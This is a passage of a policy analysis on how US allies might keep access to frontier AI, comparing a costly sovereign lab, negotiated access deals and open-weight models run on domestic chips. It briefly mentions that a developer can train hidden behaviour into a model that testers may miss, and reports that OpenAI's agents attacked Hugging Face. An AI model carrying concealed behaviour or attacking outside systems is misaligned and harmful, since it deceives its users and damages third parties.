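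The blueprint probably understates the costs. It projects $6.6 billion for the leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster of chips. Leicht estimates $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres. His figure is higher partly because he also counts the compute for experiments and for the AI agents that now write much of a lab's code. He isn't a chip expert and says his numbers could be off by a lot, but his approach better reflects what labs have to pay for.

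| Leicht's estimate over four years | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

He thinks the lab would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The blueprint relies on Europe's Gigafactories being ready by 2027, but they have been delayed, and together they would hold only about a sixth as many chips.

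Abecassis and colleagues answer that money isn't the only thing that matters, since DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. Leicht replies that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out most of the work. He adds that the lab would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, so Washington could slow it down at any time. He hopes that lobbying by Nvidia and the coalition's threat to withhold chipmaking supplies would together persuade Washington to allow the sale.

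If all went well, the lab might deploy a frontier model two years after the lab's launch. Leicht considers this the only sovereign strategy worth trying if American access becomes unreliable, but he doesn't expect governments to try it. He rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a slightly worse model won't protect anybody if the United States withholds its best ones, and that countries can import the best ones if it doesn't. This overlooks short cut-offs like the one in June, when countries could have relied on a somewhat older model of their own until access returned.

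### Access without ownership

For now, Leicht prefers that allies negotiate access, attract American investment and tie American companies to their own industries. This would cost far less than a lab and require Washington to give up much less than granting allies a vote would. Allies could pursue this approach through Altman's forum, since he already proposes access for countries that follow common rules.

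A useful access agreement would have to say what happens when the US government finds a danger. It could require the government to give 30 days' notice before restricting access, except in an emergency, and to show allied experts the evidence behind its order. It could also let hospitals and other essential services keep an older model. The list of Emirati buyers who don't need chip licences is a precedent for exempting named users. An administration that wants to act within hours would dislike the notice period, but it could probably accept the exemptions.

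The obvious criticism is that Washington would still decide whether allies have access. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned after the June order that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient lab or model. If the president can suspend an access agreement, allies can rely on it only while he wants to keep it. Leicht accepts that this approach won't work in every scenario, but hopes that allies can make themselves useful enough that the United States will want to keep them as customers.

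### Open models on domestic chips

A country that can't rely on access to closed models can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, in its own data centres. This saves it the cost of training, and nobody can take the model back. According to the blueprint, the best open models generally trail closed ones by more than six months, though by only three in some abilities.

Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this gap will stay small, because they expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. Some licences also restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications. But Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google joined a statement supporting open-weight models in July 2026, so the pressure has not yet turned the whole American industry against them.

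Chinese models carry a separate risk, because a developer can train in hidden behaviour that testers may not find. An ally could reduce the risk by keeping such a model off its most sensitive networks. The ally would also need chips and electricity to run the model. Even so, this is the only one of the three strategies that a middle-sized country can start alone, without anyone agreeing to share a model.

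### What could change their positions

Another cut-off would probably do the most to unite the allies. Leicht thinks countries that now rely on the United States might reconsider after "another Fable episode or two", and he would let them join the coalition later on worse terms. A cut-off that spared American users would be especially persuasive, because the allies could no longer think of themselves as bystanders.

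A serious accident could change minds in Washington. The administration had opposed regulation until cyber risks made it intervene, and Amodei called for a slower pace partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a frightened government may tighten its control, as it did in June, instead of sharing it. The allies would have a better chance of getting a share if they had already drafted terms that Washington could adopt quickly.

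American legislation may give the allies an earlier chance. The White House accord says its steps might become law, and Amodei's November essay proposes legal requirements for testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. If Congress takes up such a bill, allies could lobby for a clause that shares the evaluators' findings with them. That would be far easier to get than a treaty and would give them part of what they want from inspections.

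The talks with China could also make the allies more important. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit training, they would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help control the supply of chips to everyone else. Those four could then ask for a say in the limits in return for enforcing them.
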